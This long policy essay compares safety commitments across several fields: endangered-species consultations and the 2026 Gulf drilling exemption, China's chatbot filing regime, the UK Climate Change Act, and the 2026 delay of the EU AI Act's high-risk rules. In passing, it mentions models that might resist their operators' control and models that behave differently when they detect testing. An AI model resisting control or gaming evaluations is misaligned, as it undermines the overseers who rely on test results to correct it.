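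The wildlife agency's opinion is technically only advice. Biber explains that other agencies rarely defy it because private citizens can sue, and a court will almost always stop the project. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, although the dam was nearly complete and had cost more than $110 million. Congress later exempted the dam by adding a clause to a spending law.

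Conflicts on that scale are rare. *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (Li, 2017) summarises for Congress a study of all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and April 2015. Li, a conservation lawyer, had published the study with a colleague as *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (2015). The service found jeopardy twice and stopped no project. Half of the informal consultations took 13 days or less, and half of the formal ones took 62 days or less.

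Between 1987 and 1991 the service had been stricter. Li reports 350 jeopardy findings from about 73,500 consultations, and agencies abandoned 18 projects as a result. Two unusually large consultations produced 63 per cent of the findings, which is probably why Biber gives about 130 for the same years.

The number of findings may have fallen to two because agencies learned to design projects that do less harm, in which case the sign-off right works even when it isn't used. More worryingly, the service may also have become reluctant to object. Li, who then worked for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, thought that both had happened and pointed to budget cuts, a growing workload and political pressure. *Same law, diverging practice* also describes shortages of money and staff at the wildlife agencies as the number of protected species rises.

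Comparing the two wildlife agencies suggests that the reviewer matters as well as the law. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) analysed the 24,893 consultations that the National Marine Fisheries Service recorded from 2000 to mid-2017 and found jeopardy in 72, a rate well over a hundred times the Fish and Wildlife Service's. Different species, projects and years may explain part of the gap, but both agencies applied the same legal standard. All 72 projects could still go ahead if their sponsors adopted the alternatives.

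The same data show how lead agencies would have judged their own projects. Their predictions matched the marine agency's conclusions 79 per cent of the time. Where they differed, the lead agency had underestimated the harm in 71 per cent of cases. In 22 consultations, the lead agency predicted that its plan was unlikely to harm a species, but the marine agency concluded that the plan would jeopardise the species' survival. Evans and colleagues assumed that the marine agency was right whenever the two disagreed, though they admit this may not always be true, and their research came largely from Defenders of Wildlife. But even if the marine agency was wrong in half of those 22 cases, self-assessment would have let through 11 seriously harmful projects.

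The EPA was among the agencies that tended to underestimate harm, while the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges harbours, tended to overestimate it. Having a protective mission evidently does not make an agency cautious about every kind of harm. The Corps consulted about six times as often as any other agency, and it may have learned from this to expect objections.

### The 2026 exemption

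Politicians can also bypass a sign-off right. In May 2025 the marine agency found that oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remained, and required measures to prevent ship strikes. On 31 March 2026 the exemption committee exempted the whole drilling programme from section 7. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) lists only two earlier exemptions, in 1979 and 1992, neither on national security grounds.

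The act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds one necessary for national security. He had made that finding, so the committee did not weigh the whale against the oil. In their Federal Register order, *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the members reasoned that the usual tests therefore did not apply, including whether the project had a reasonable alternative. They kept the protective measures already in the drilling agencies' plans but lifted the duty to avoid jeopardising the species, which had given the wildlife agency its power to require more.

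In his finding, the defence secretary argued mainly that lawsuits by non-governmental organisations over the wildlife agencies' opinions threatened oil production and so military readiness, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. The committee thus suspended section 7 because of the lawsuits that had made it effective. In June a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the marine agency's 2025 analysis because the exemption had made the case moot, as Farah (2026) reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*. Several groups have also sued over the exemption itself.

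The Trump administration has also proposed giving economic considerations more weight in decisions about whether and how to protect a species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026). This change would leave the sign-off right in place but could reduce the number of species it covers.

### China's gate for chatbots

China's sign-off right for AI belongs to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), rather than to an industrial ministry. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing for a planned US-China dialogue on AI safety, describes this filing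 system as the main clearance mechanism for such services.

The CAC has powerful backing. The Communist Party commission above it includes Cai Qi, one of the party's top leaders and Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. An economy ministry would find the CAC much harder to ignore than the European Commission found a set of transport indicators.

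Zhuang's two jobs also help to explain what the gate is for. The CAC's remit covers online information, public opinion, algorithms and data. The technical standard behind the filing, first published in 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medical advice. Some of these are ordinary consumer protection, and others are censorship. The test covers what a chatbot tells its users, so a refusal to explain how to make a bomb may help a company pass. It does not measure whether the underlying model could help an expert build a biological weapon, or whether it would resist its operators' control.

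The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model that is very good at breaking into computers and use it internally without filing anything. Although the CAC is a strong regulator, it had to accommodate the growth goal when it wrote the rules. Its first draft, in April 2023, was stricter about the accuracy of training data and outputs. The final version, which it issued three months later jointly with six other bodies, including the economic planning commission and the industry ministry, put more emphasis on encouraging innovation.

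No Chinese body holds a similar gate for frontier risk, meaning the dangers that come from what the most capable models can do. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", which it also finds in the United States, between the institutions that know how to test such models and those that can give orders. In China the authority lies with many bodies:

- The industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards.
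- The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and computing infrastructure.
- The science ministry funds research.
- The public security and state security ministries deal with cybercrime and intelligence threats.
- The army follows military uses through its own channels.

Most of the expertise is elsewhere. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The closest thing to an official list of these risks is the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre issued in September 2025 under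 the CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and grades risks by severity. The framework is only guidance, so developers can ignore it without losing the right to release a model.

Asia Society judges China partly by whether it has a counterpart to the US testing centre, which may understate what China's system could do. Reports of AI threats that go through the CAC can reach the top leadership quickly, and leaders who took frontier risk seriously could extend the existing filing system to cover it. They would still need testers with access to the models, and Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as American testers do.

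### Which devices changed decisions

Legal force does not always predict results. The White House budget review had no statutory veto but changed more rules than many formal powers do, because the president stood behind it. Hydropower advice became effective once Congress had strengthened it and some of the advisers could also impose conditions. The wildlife agencies' findings bound other agencies mainly because citizens could go to court. In each case, someone outside the lead agency could impose consequences on it for ignoring the added goal.

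The Welsh government had nobody in that position. It produced strategies, indicators and some new offices, but its evaluators identified few measures that ministers would not have adopted anyway. China's filing system very probably changes what chatbots say, because companies train and filter them to pass, though the regulator does not publish the applications it rejects. So far, China has produced only documents on frontier risk.

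Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise that the Chinese regulator lacks, but developers can decline its tests and ministers don't have to follow its advice. A law requiring the technology department to publish the institute's findings, and to give reasons in court for rejecting them, would give the institute about as much power as the hydropower agencies have. Letting it hold back a model until the developer fixed a dangerous flaw would bring its power closer to that under section 7, but would also give ministers a reason to add a security exemption.

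## Binding targets, independent advisers and the cost of reversal

The committee that exempted Gulf oil drilling from section 7 in 2026 released the US government from a legal promise that had become inconvenient. Economists call the general problem time inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. The policy a government sincerely prefers when it makes a promise may not be the one it prefers when the costs arrive.

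Safety rules are especially exposed to this. A government that announces compulsory tests for AI models, starting in three years, gets credit immediately. When the date comes, firms complain about having to pay for the tests, while the accident that the tests might prevent is still hypothetical. Postponing them then looks attractive even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

Firms can anticipate that a government may delay or drop a rule, and their doubt can make this more likely. Suppose a developer could spend €10 million now on preparing for the tests, which would save it €25 million in rushed work and fines if the rule takes effect. If it thinks the rule has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, the expected saving is €15 million, so it prepares. At 30 per cent, the expected saving is €7.5 million, so it waits. If most firms wait, few are ready on the starting date, and the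 government has a better reason to postpone.

Campos and colleagues report one estimate of how much such doubt reduces investment. Lim and Yurukoglu studied American electricity companies, whose regulators can cut the allowed returns after a company has built its power lines. They estimated that the companies would own 59 per cent more capital in the long run if regulators could credibly promise not to do this. The estimate comes from an economic model fitted to data and concerns electricity rather than safety.

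### Raising the price of a broken promise

A commitment device makes a promise harder to break. It may make reversal slower, for example because only parliament can change a date, or more visible, because an independent body reports every year on missed targets. It may also expose reversal to challenge, because a court can strike the change down or because companies that relied on the promise when they invested will fight to keep it.

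Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule causes the government a different amount of political trouble each year, with every level from 0 to 100 equally likely. The government values the protection at 40, so without a device it drops the rule as soon as the trouble exceeds 40. A device that adds a penalty of 30 for reversal raises that limit to 70.

| Price of reversal | Chance that the rule survives one year | Chance that it survives five years |
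| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 1% |
| 30 | 70% | 17% |
| 50 | 90% | 59% |

Small yearly risks of reversal add up, so a promise about the distant future needs a stronger commitment device than a promise about next year. A rule's survival also depends heavily on who is in power. If an election brought in a government that placed no value on the protection, a rule with a reversal cost of 50 would have only a 3 per cent chance of surviving five years.

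### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best-known device of this kind. The House of Commons passed it almost unanimously, with only five Conservatives voting against. It set a legally binding target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050, originally 80 per cent below the 1990 level. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019.

A target 42 years away binds nobody in office, so the Act breaks it into shorter periods. The cycle works as follows:

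1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a "carbon budget", a cap on the country's total emissions over five years.
2. The government proposes a level and Parliament votes on it, about 12 years before the period begins.
3. The government must then prepare policies capable of meeting the budget.
4. The committee reports on progress every year, and the government has to respond.

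The committee cannot give orders. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), David Cameron, then the Conservative opposition leader, wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, but the Labour government kept that decision for ministers. Ministers must respond to the committee's recommendations but may reject them, and they have ignored its advice on diets and airport expansion. The Act also leaves the choice of policies to the government.

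For *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018) interviewed 33 officials, politicians, business people and policy experts. They concluded that the Act had created a routine of setting targets and reporting on them, and that the committee had given all sides an agreed set of facts to argue from. They also concluded that support for climate action had survived ten years of political and economic turbulence.

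The routine had less influence on other departments. The Act informed debates about airports, shale gas and flooding, but it was unclear whether it had changed the decisions. Investors said they could rely on the targets much more than on the policies meant to achieve them. Fankhauser and his colleagues feared that the gap between the two would widen, and proposed a legal deadline for publishing plans. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) later reported that interviewees disagreed about whether the Act protected against backsliding.

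Interviews like these are good evidence of how officials work but weaker evidence of the Act's effect on emissions, because nobody can know what Britain would have emitted without it. The researchers call the Act a major driver of the change in electricity generation, where the low-carbon share rose from 20 to 45 per cent by 2016, but the falling cost of wind and solar power would have helped anyway.

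The worry about plans proved justified. In 2021 the government set a carbon budget for 2033 to 2037 in law and published a plan to meet it. The High Court ruled the plan unlawful in July 2022 because it gave too little detail. Ministers published a new one in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court ruled that one unlawful too. It gave the government a year to try again, and later extended the deadline to October 2025 because of the general election. The court could require a new plan, but ministers still chose the policies.

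The next budget, for 2038 to 2042, tested the Act after the consensus behind it had broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, and Reform UK, then leading in the polls, had promised to drop the net-zero target. The committee had recommended cutting emissions by 87 per cent from the 1990 level. Ministers accepted this in a June 2026 statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). They also agreed to hold the debate in the full House of Commons instead of a small committee, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), so opponents had to argue their case in public.

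On 24 June the Commons approved the carbon budget by 238 votes to 94, as CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reported. A day earlier the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about energy prices and lost industry, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The statement did not block the order.

The Act had outlived the agreement that produced it, but only under a government that still supported it. Parliament could repeal it with one ordinary act. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a repeal proposal by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie on the Commons timetable for 2 September 2026, though an opposition member's motion of this kind has almost no chance of becoming law. A government can also keep the target but change the policies under it. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that in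 October the finance minister, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" focused on keeping bills low. The Act permits such a change as long as the government can still show how it will meet its carbon budgets.

Some other countries, like Britain, have firmer targets than policies. For *Mapping variation in institutions for climate policymaking* (2023), Zwar, Edenhofer and colleagues interviewed 22 experts in Germany, the UK, Sweden and Australia. They found that climate laws and advisory bodies mostly supplied shared knowledge and repeatedly put climate change back on the political agenda. Few dealt with carrying out policies or compensating people who lost from them.

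### Climate laws and emissions

The most cited statistical result comes from Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*. They studied 1,092 laws and executive orders on cutting emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. Each new measure was associated with 0.78 per cent lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output during its first three years, and 1.79 per cent lower after that.

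These percentages apply to each law, though people often repeat them as the effect of climate legislation as a whole. By the same estimate, five laws more than three years old would make a country's emission intensity about 8.6 per cent lower than it would be without them.

The result is a correlation. Eskander and Fankhauser could not rule out that growing public concern in a country led to both new laws and lower emissions. The findings on climate ministries have the same problem.

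Two of their other findings bear more directly on commitment. Acts of parliament accounted for nearly all of the association, while executive orders had no significant one. This is consistent with companies being persuaded to invest by laws that are harder to undo, although parliaments may also pass acts mainly when support is already broad. The long-term association was also far stronger where the rule of law was strong, at 2.43 per cent per law for a country with a rule-of-law score of 0.9, compared with 0.27 per cent for one with a score of 0.1.

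Administrative capacity seems to matter in a similar way. Campos and colleagues describe research on how Ireland and Finland tried to reproduce the British Act but got weaker results, partly because their monitoring capacity and enforcement differed from Britain's. They also cite an argument that decades of privatisation and civil service cuts have left Britain with too few staff to carry out its Act.

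There is less evidence for independent advisers than for laws. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found that long-term emission targets were associated with faster cuts, especially when governments set them as a reduction from a fixed past level. But advisory bodies were present in only 11 per cent of their observations, too few to isolate an effect. The case for copying the Climate Change Committee therefore depends mainly on interviews.

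### How long policies last

Jordan and Moore (2022), in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, found that 48 of the 58 instruments the EU had adopted since 1992 to limit climate change were still in force in 2019. They give this as 81 per cent, although 48 out of 58 is 83 per cent. Measures aimed mainly at greenhouse gases had the highest survival rate, at 96 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for those on renewable energy.

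The count is descriptive, so it cannot show why instruments lasted. It also measures survival, which is easier to achieve than effectiveness. The EU's emissions trading system survived for years with a carbon price too low to drive deep cuts in emissions. Jordan and Moore thought the EU had kept its general direction by revising individual instruments while keeping its long-term goals, and they expected harder tests in the 2020s. One came in 2025, when the European Commission reversed its ban on combustion engines, according to Campos and colleagues.

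By the same measure, the AI Act has survived, because its rules for high-risk systems are still law even though most do not yet apply. A measure of how long AI laws last would have to include starting dates, exemptions and enforcement, as well as whether a law exists.

The evidence that comes closest to showing cause and effect concerns fuel taxes after the 1970s oil shocks. Campos and colleagues report that Finnegan and co-authors compared countries that give parties seats in proportion to their votes with countries where the winner in each district takes the seat. Proportional countries with strong welfare states kept their fuel taxes high, while winner-takes-all countries let theirs fall by 20 to 40 per cent in real terms over the next decade.

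The price shock came from outside and hit every country, so differences in how governments responded are more informative than an ordinary comparison. But countries did not get their voting systems at random, and the protection held only where trade unions supported the taxes or stayed neutral.

### Germany, Britain and the upper house

Solar power shows the same contrast. Germany and Britain both guaranteed producers a fixed price for solar electricity and charged the cost to consumers. By 2012 German consumers were paying about €7 billion a year. Britain cut support for new installations by 64 to 85 per cent in 2016, when the annual cost was about £1 billion. Germany's larger economy explains only a small part of that gap.

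German governments are usually coalitions, so voters found it harder to blame one party for higher bills. Energy-intensive firms had negotiated exemptions, and a more generous welfare system softened the cost for poorer households. By then the renewable energy industry also employed many people, and the states where they worked had seats in the upper house of parliament.

In March 2012 the upper house, which represents the states, blocked a government bill that would have cut solar payments sharply. The states are an example of a veto point, a place in the political system where somebody can stop a change. Parliament still passed a revised law in June with cuts of 20 to 29 per cent, but the states had forced the government to settle for a smaller reduction than it first proposed.

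The British government faced no similar obstacle, and it had a commitment device that worked in the opposite direction. The Treasury had capped the total cost of energy policies that consumers paid for through their bills. When forecast costs exceeded the cap in 2015, the energy department had to cut spending immediately. The cap was precise and backed by a powerful ministry, so it took priority over the carbon target, which allowed years to catch up.

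A comparison of two countries cannot separate all these causes. Veto points can also hinder protection, because they tend to favor whichever interest gets its rules into law first. Campos and colleagues cite a study finding that rich democracies with more veto points adopted fewer climate policies. They also note that Britain phased out coal quickly after 2015 because the coal industry had few formal channels to resist.

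They also help only when someone wants to use them. Either the European Parliament or the member governments could have blocked the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, but both agreed to it. Germany's solar industry had given the states a reason to object, and AI safety has no industry with comparable influence. Companies that test and audit AI systems could grow into one, but they would be lobbying against much larger developers.

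### What courts add

A court can block a government's decisions, and an election does not immediately change the court. In a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands confirmed in 2019 that the Dutch government had to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Ministers had been planning a smaller cut and could not simply decide to miss the new target.

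But the judges did not choose the measures. Campos and colleagues report that the Netherlands met part of the obligation with foreign carbon credits instead of cuts at home. The pandemic also reduced traffic and industrial activity in the final year, so the emissions figures overstate what the ruling achieved.

In the 2021 Neubauer case, Germany's Constitutional Court looked further ahead. It struck down parts of the national climate law because the law specified too little about emissions after 2030, which threatened to leave younger people with drastic restrictions later. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut in emissions and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

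In 2024 parliament loosened the same law by ending ministries' automatic duty to correct overshoots in their own sectors. The earlier ruling on targets had still allowed changes to the mechanisms for meeting them.

Courts also hear cases brought by industry. Campos and colleagues report that climate advocates succeeded in 42 per cent of American cases, a lower rate than in most other groups of countries. They suggest that rules that make it easy for campaigners to sue also make it easy for industry. These rates depend on which cases people choose to bring, so they are a poor guide to how judges would treat a typical dispute.

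A legislature can still repeal a law that sets binding targets if it is willing to accept the political consequences. Canada repealed its law implementing the Kyoto climate agreement in 2012, and Australia repealed its Clean Energy Act in 2014. After a repeal, courts can do little unless a constitution or treaty imposes the same duty.

### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act is the nearest equivalent in AI law to the Climate Change Committee. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, and they advise the AI Office on general-purpose models.

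The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter duties on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate the model and can ultimately restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

| | UK Climate Change Committee | EU scientific panel |
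| --- | --- | --- |
| When it gives advice | Every year and before each carbon budget | On request, or when it suspects a serious risk |
| Who receives it | Ministers and Parliament | The AI Office |
| Duty to answer | The government must respond | The Commission may act on an alert |
| Yardstick | Tonnes of emissions | Expert judgement about a particular model |
| Strongest consequence | A court can rule the government's plan unlawful | The Commission can take a model off the market |

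The panel can trigger stronger measures against a company, but the committee constrains the government more. An alert makes it harder for the Commission to do nothing mainly if outsiders know about it, and the article that creates the alerts does not require the Commission to publish them or explain its response.

The panel has had little time to show how it will use this power. The Commission invited applications to join the panel only in June 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to start more than a year later. An early alert would test the Commission as much as the developer, because the department that received it also promotes European AI.

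Governments also have the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The report could give ministers an agreed set of facts, as the Climate Change Committee's reports did in Britain, but no law requires any government to respond to it.

### Why AI safety has no carbon budget

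Carbon targets work as commitments partly because almost everyone accepts the unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a car or a steelworks. Officials can estimate national emissions fairly accurately from fuel use, and scientists can relate global emissions to future warming. When the Dutch court confirmed a 25 per cent cut, it could rely on a range that international climate scientists had already published.

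Several numbers could serve as a binding target for AI safety, but each has a serious flaw. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than the harm the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable sign of capability.

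Scores on tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly. But they depend on which tests the examiners choose and how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Counting incidents would measure real harm, but only after it occurs, and a low count is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes, as was the case with oil spill figures before Deepwater Horizon.

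These numbers also cannot be added together. A country could reduce chatbot errors in medicine while its developers built models that were better at helping with cyberattacks, and there is no accepted way to weigh the two and determine whether the country had become safer overall. Campos and colleagues note that independent central banks can target inflation, a single variable with fairly quick feedback, while climate policy has to work over decades of uncertainty. AI safety lacks a single variable to target and, for its worst risks, quick feedback.

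The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and other parts because reactors have known components and decades of operating records. Frontier AI models change every few months, and nobody can yet break one down into parts with known failure rates.

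The lack of a number also changes what a prudent government should lock in. A limit written into law today could be too loose or needlessly strict within two years, so a rigid promise would be credible but could commit the government to a bad rule. Leaving everything to a ministry's discretion would bring back the original credibility problem. Jordan and Moore describe review clauses, which require lawmakers to reconsider a measure by a fixed date, as one way to keep a policy up to date. For AI, such a clause would protect safety better if the existing rule stayed in force until lawmakers agreed on a replacement.

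Governments can also make binding promises about procedure without agreeing on a numerical target. For example, a law could require them to publish a testing institute's findings and give reasons for rejecting them, even if there is no agreed measure of safety. In Britain the High Court twice rejected a climate plan because of what ministers had failed to explain, and judges could similarly check whether a test report was missing or a reply gave no reasons. They could not easily tell how rigorous the institute's tests were, which would depend on its staff, its access to the models and its freedom to publish unwelcome results.

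## Delaying and simplifying a law already passed

The regulation that postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. The Act's starting dates had looked like a strong commitment, because only a new law could change them and companies had two years' notice.

### How the law came to depend on technical standards

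The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, began on 2 February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and border control were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

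The high-risk rules are general. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act doesn't specify an error rate or a test. EU product laws usually leave such details to harmonised standards, which private standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it has met the legal requirement unless they have evidence it hasn't.

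Companies can comply without standards, but they have to show that their own method is good enough. Manufacturers of products such as lifts and toys can sometimes assess a product themselves, but if it contains a high-risk AI system, they may do so only after applying harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitutes for them, that cover every requirement. Otherwise they must hire an outside assessor approved by a national authority. If the government has not set up that authority, a manufacturer without standards to follow may also have no assessor to hire.

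In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request to match the final law and gave them until the end of August, which they also missed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared that month. The others are still in development.

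Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, pointed to the scale of the task and to disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation. Many of the experts work for industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half the members of the main committee came from companies or consultancies. Firms that wanted a later start therefore had some influence over the pace, but this doesn't show that they deliberately delayed the work. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed it up, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

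Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act and approve assessors.

### How a technical delay became a political one

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He estimated that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year and argued that accumulated rules were holding back its technology firms. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made competitiveness the main theme of her second term. Stan reports that from February 2025 the Commission proposed about a dozen "omnibus" bills, which amend several laws at once, in fields from defence to farming. In slides for member governments in its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission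 described simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness".

Requests to postpone the AI Act soon followed. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause the next day. In September Draghi said the high-risk rules should be postponed, and on 18 November France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November.

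The Commission's consultations supported part of the case for delay. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that companies developing AI most often named missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle. Small firms on a special panel most often named uncertainty about the law's scope and rules (30 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for access to standards and guidance). A later date would not tell these firms whether the law covers them. Consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations argued against slowing down, and respondents of all kinds opposed a major overhaul.

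The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the high-risk rules apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. The latest possible starting dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and made these the fixed dates. This gave firms certainty, and slow work on the standards no longer delays the rules automatically, but the rules also cannot start sooner if the standards arrive early.

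Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but were still divided over AI in products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records. The Council followed on 29 June, and the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the regulation on 24 July. (The Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the Official Journal.)

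The August deadline weakened opponents of the delay. Supporters of a strict law already in force can normally keep it by refusing to change it. If they had refused this time, the rules would have started with no standards and too few authorities, so even supporters of the Act had a reason to accept a postponement.

### What changed and what stayed

The table shows the main changes in the European Union's regulation, with two parts of the Act that it left on schedule.

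| Treatment | Part of the AI Act | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postponed | High-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and border control (Annex III) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Postponed | High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Postponed | Each country's "sandbox", where firms test new AI under supervision | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
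| Postponed | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Simplified | AI literacy of staff | Firms ensure a sufficient level | Firms take measures to support it |
| Simplified | Technical documentation | Short form for small firms | Short form for mid-sized firms too |
| Simplified | Registration of systems that the provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Full entry in a public database | Shorter entry |
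| Kept | Rules on general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Kept | Original bans | From 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Added | "Nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No explicit ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The high-risk rules were the hardest to defend. They depended on standards and authorities that did not exist, and their costs would have fallen on employers, banks and manufacturers in every member state. Many of the people the rules protect, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, would never learn that AI had harmed them.

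The rules on general-purpose models needed less preparation. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them and relied instead on a code of practice, which outside experts had drafted and most of the leading developers had signed. The AI Office was already in place to supervise the developers, and the duties had applied for a year. A delay would have done little for European industry because most of the affected developers were American, though the US government, which opposed much of the EU's digital regulation, would have welcomed one.

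Lawmakers strengthened the AI Act where the harm was visible. The Commission's proposal did not ban nudifier apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. After a public outcry in early 2026 over sexualised images of real people produced by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, lawmakers added a ban. It covers apps built to make such images, and general image generators if the images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers also gave existing systems four months to start marking AI-generated content, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

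Lawmakers resisted some of the Commission's other cuts. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to make their staff AI-literate with a duty on governments to encourage literacy, but lawmakers kept a lighter duty on companies. They also kept a rule, which the Commission wanted to abolish, that providers must register when they decide that their own system in a high-risk field is exempt. Without it, there would have been no public list of these decisions. The Commission estimated that registering costs about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU.

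The AI Office can now inspect companies on site and charge daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for the AI systems it supervises. Officials expected it to supervise at least 230 systems and up to 100 more inside large platforms. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. It still had to find money for the other 38.

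### Whether companies needed more time

The best argument for postponing the rules is that companies would have spent money guessing what the standards would require. Suppose a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants had designed its own accuracy tests in 2026. If a standard published in 2027 required different tests, the firm would have had to repeat the work or defend its method to regulators in several countries. Large firms can afford the lawyers for this, but many small ones can't.

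That argument is strongest for AI in products and for biometric systems such as facial recognition, because these may need an outside assessor. Makers of most other Annex III systems, including those for hiring and education, can assess themselves even without standards. Yet the delay was 16 months for these systems and 12 for products, partly because the Annex III rules were due a year earlier, when none of the standards was ready.

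The Commission also had alternatives, since the AI Act lets it write "common specifications" as official substitutes for late standards. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that it might consider temporary solutions if the standards were late. The preamble to the 2026 regulation lists late specifications and guidance among the reasons for the delay, although the Commission writes much of this material itself. For general-purpose models, by contrast, it had a code of practice ready about a year after the Act became law. Lawmakers also required providers of image generators to install "reasonable and adequate" safeguards within about four months, although no harmonised standard defined them.

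Postponement also rewards companies that prepared slowly. A firm that paid to be ready by August 2026 now competes for another 16 months with rivals that did not, and both will have less reason to believe the next deadline. The consumer groups that opposed the delay warned of this effect on investment. The Act's grace period adds to the problem by exempting designs that reach the market before the new deadline.

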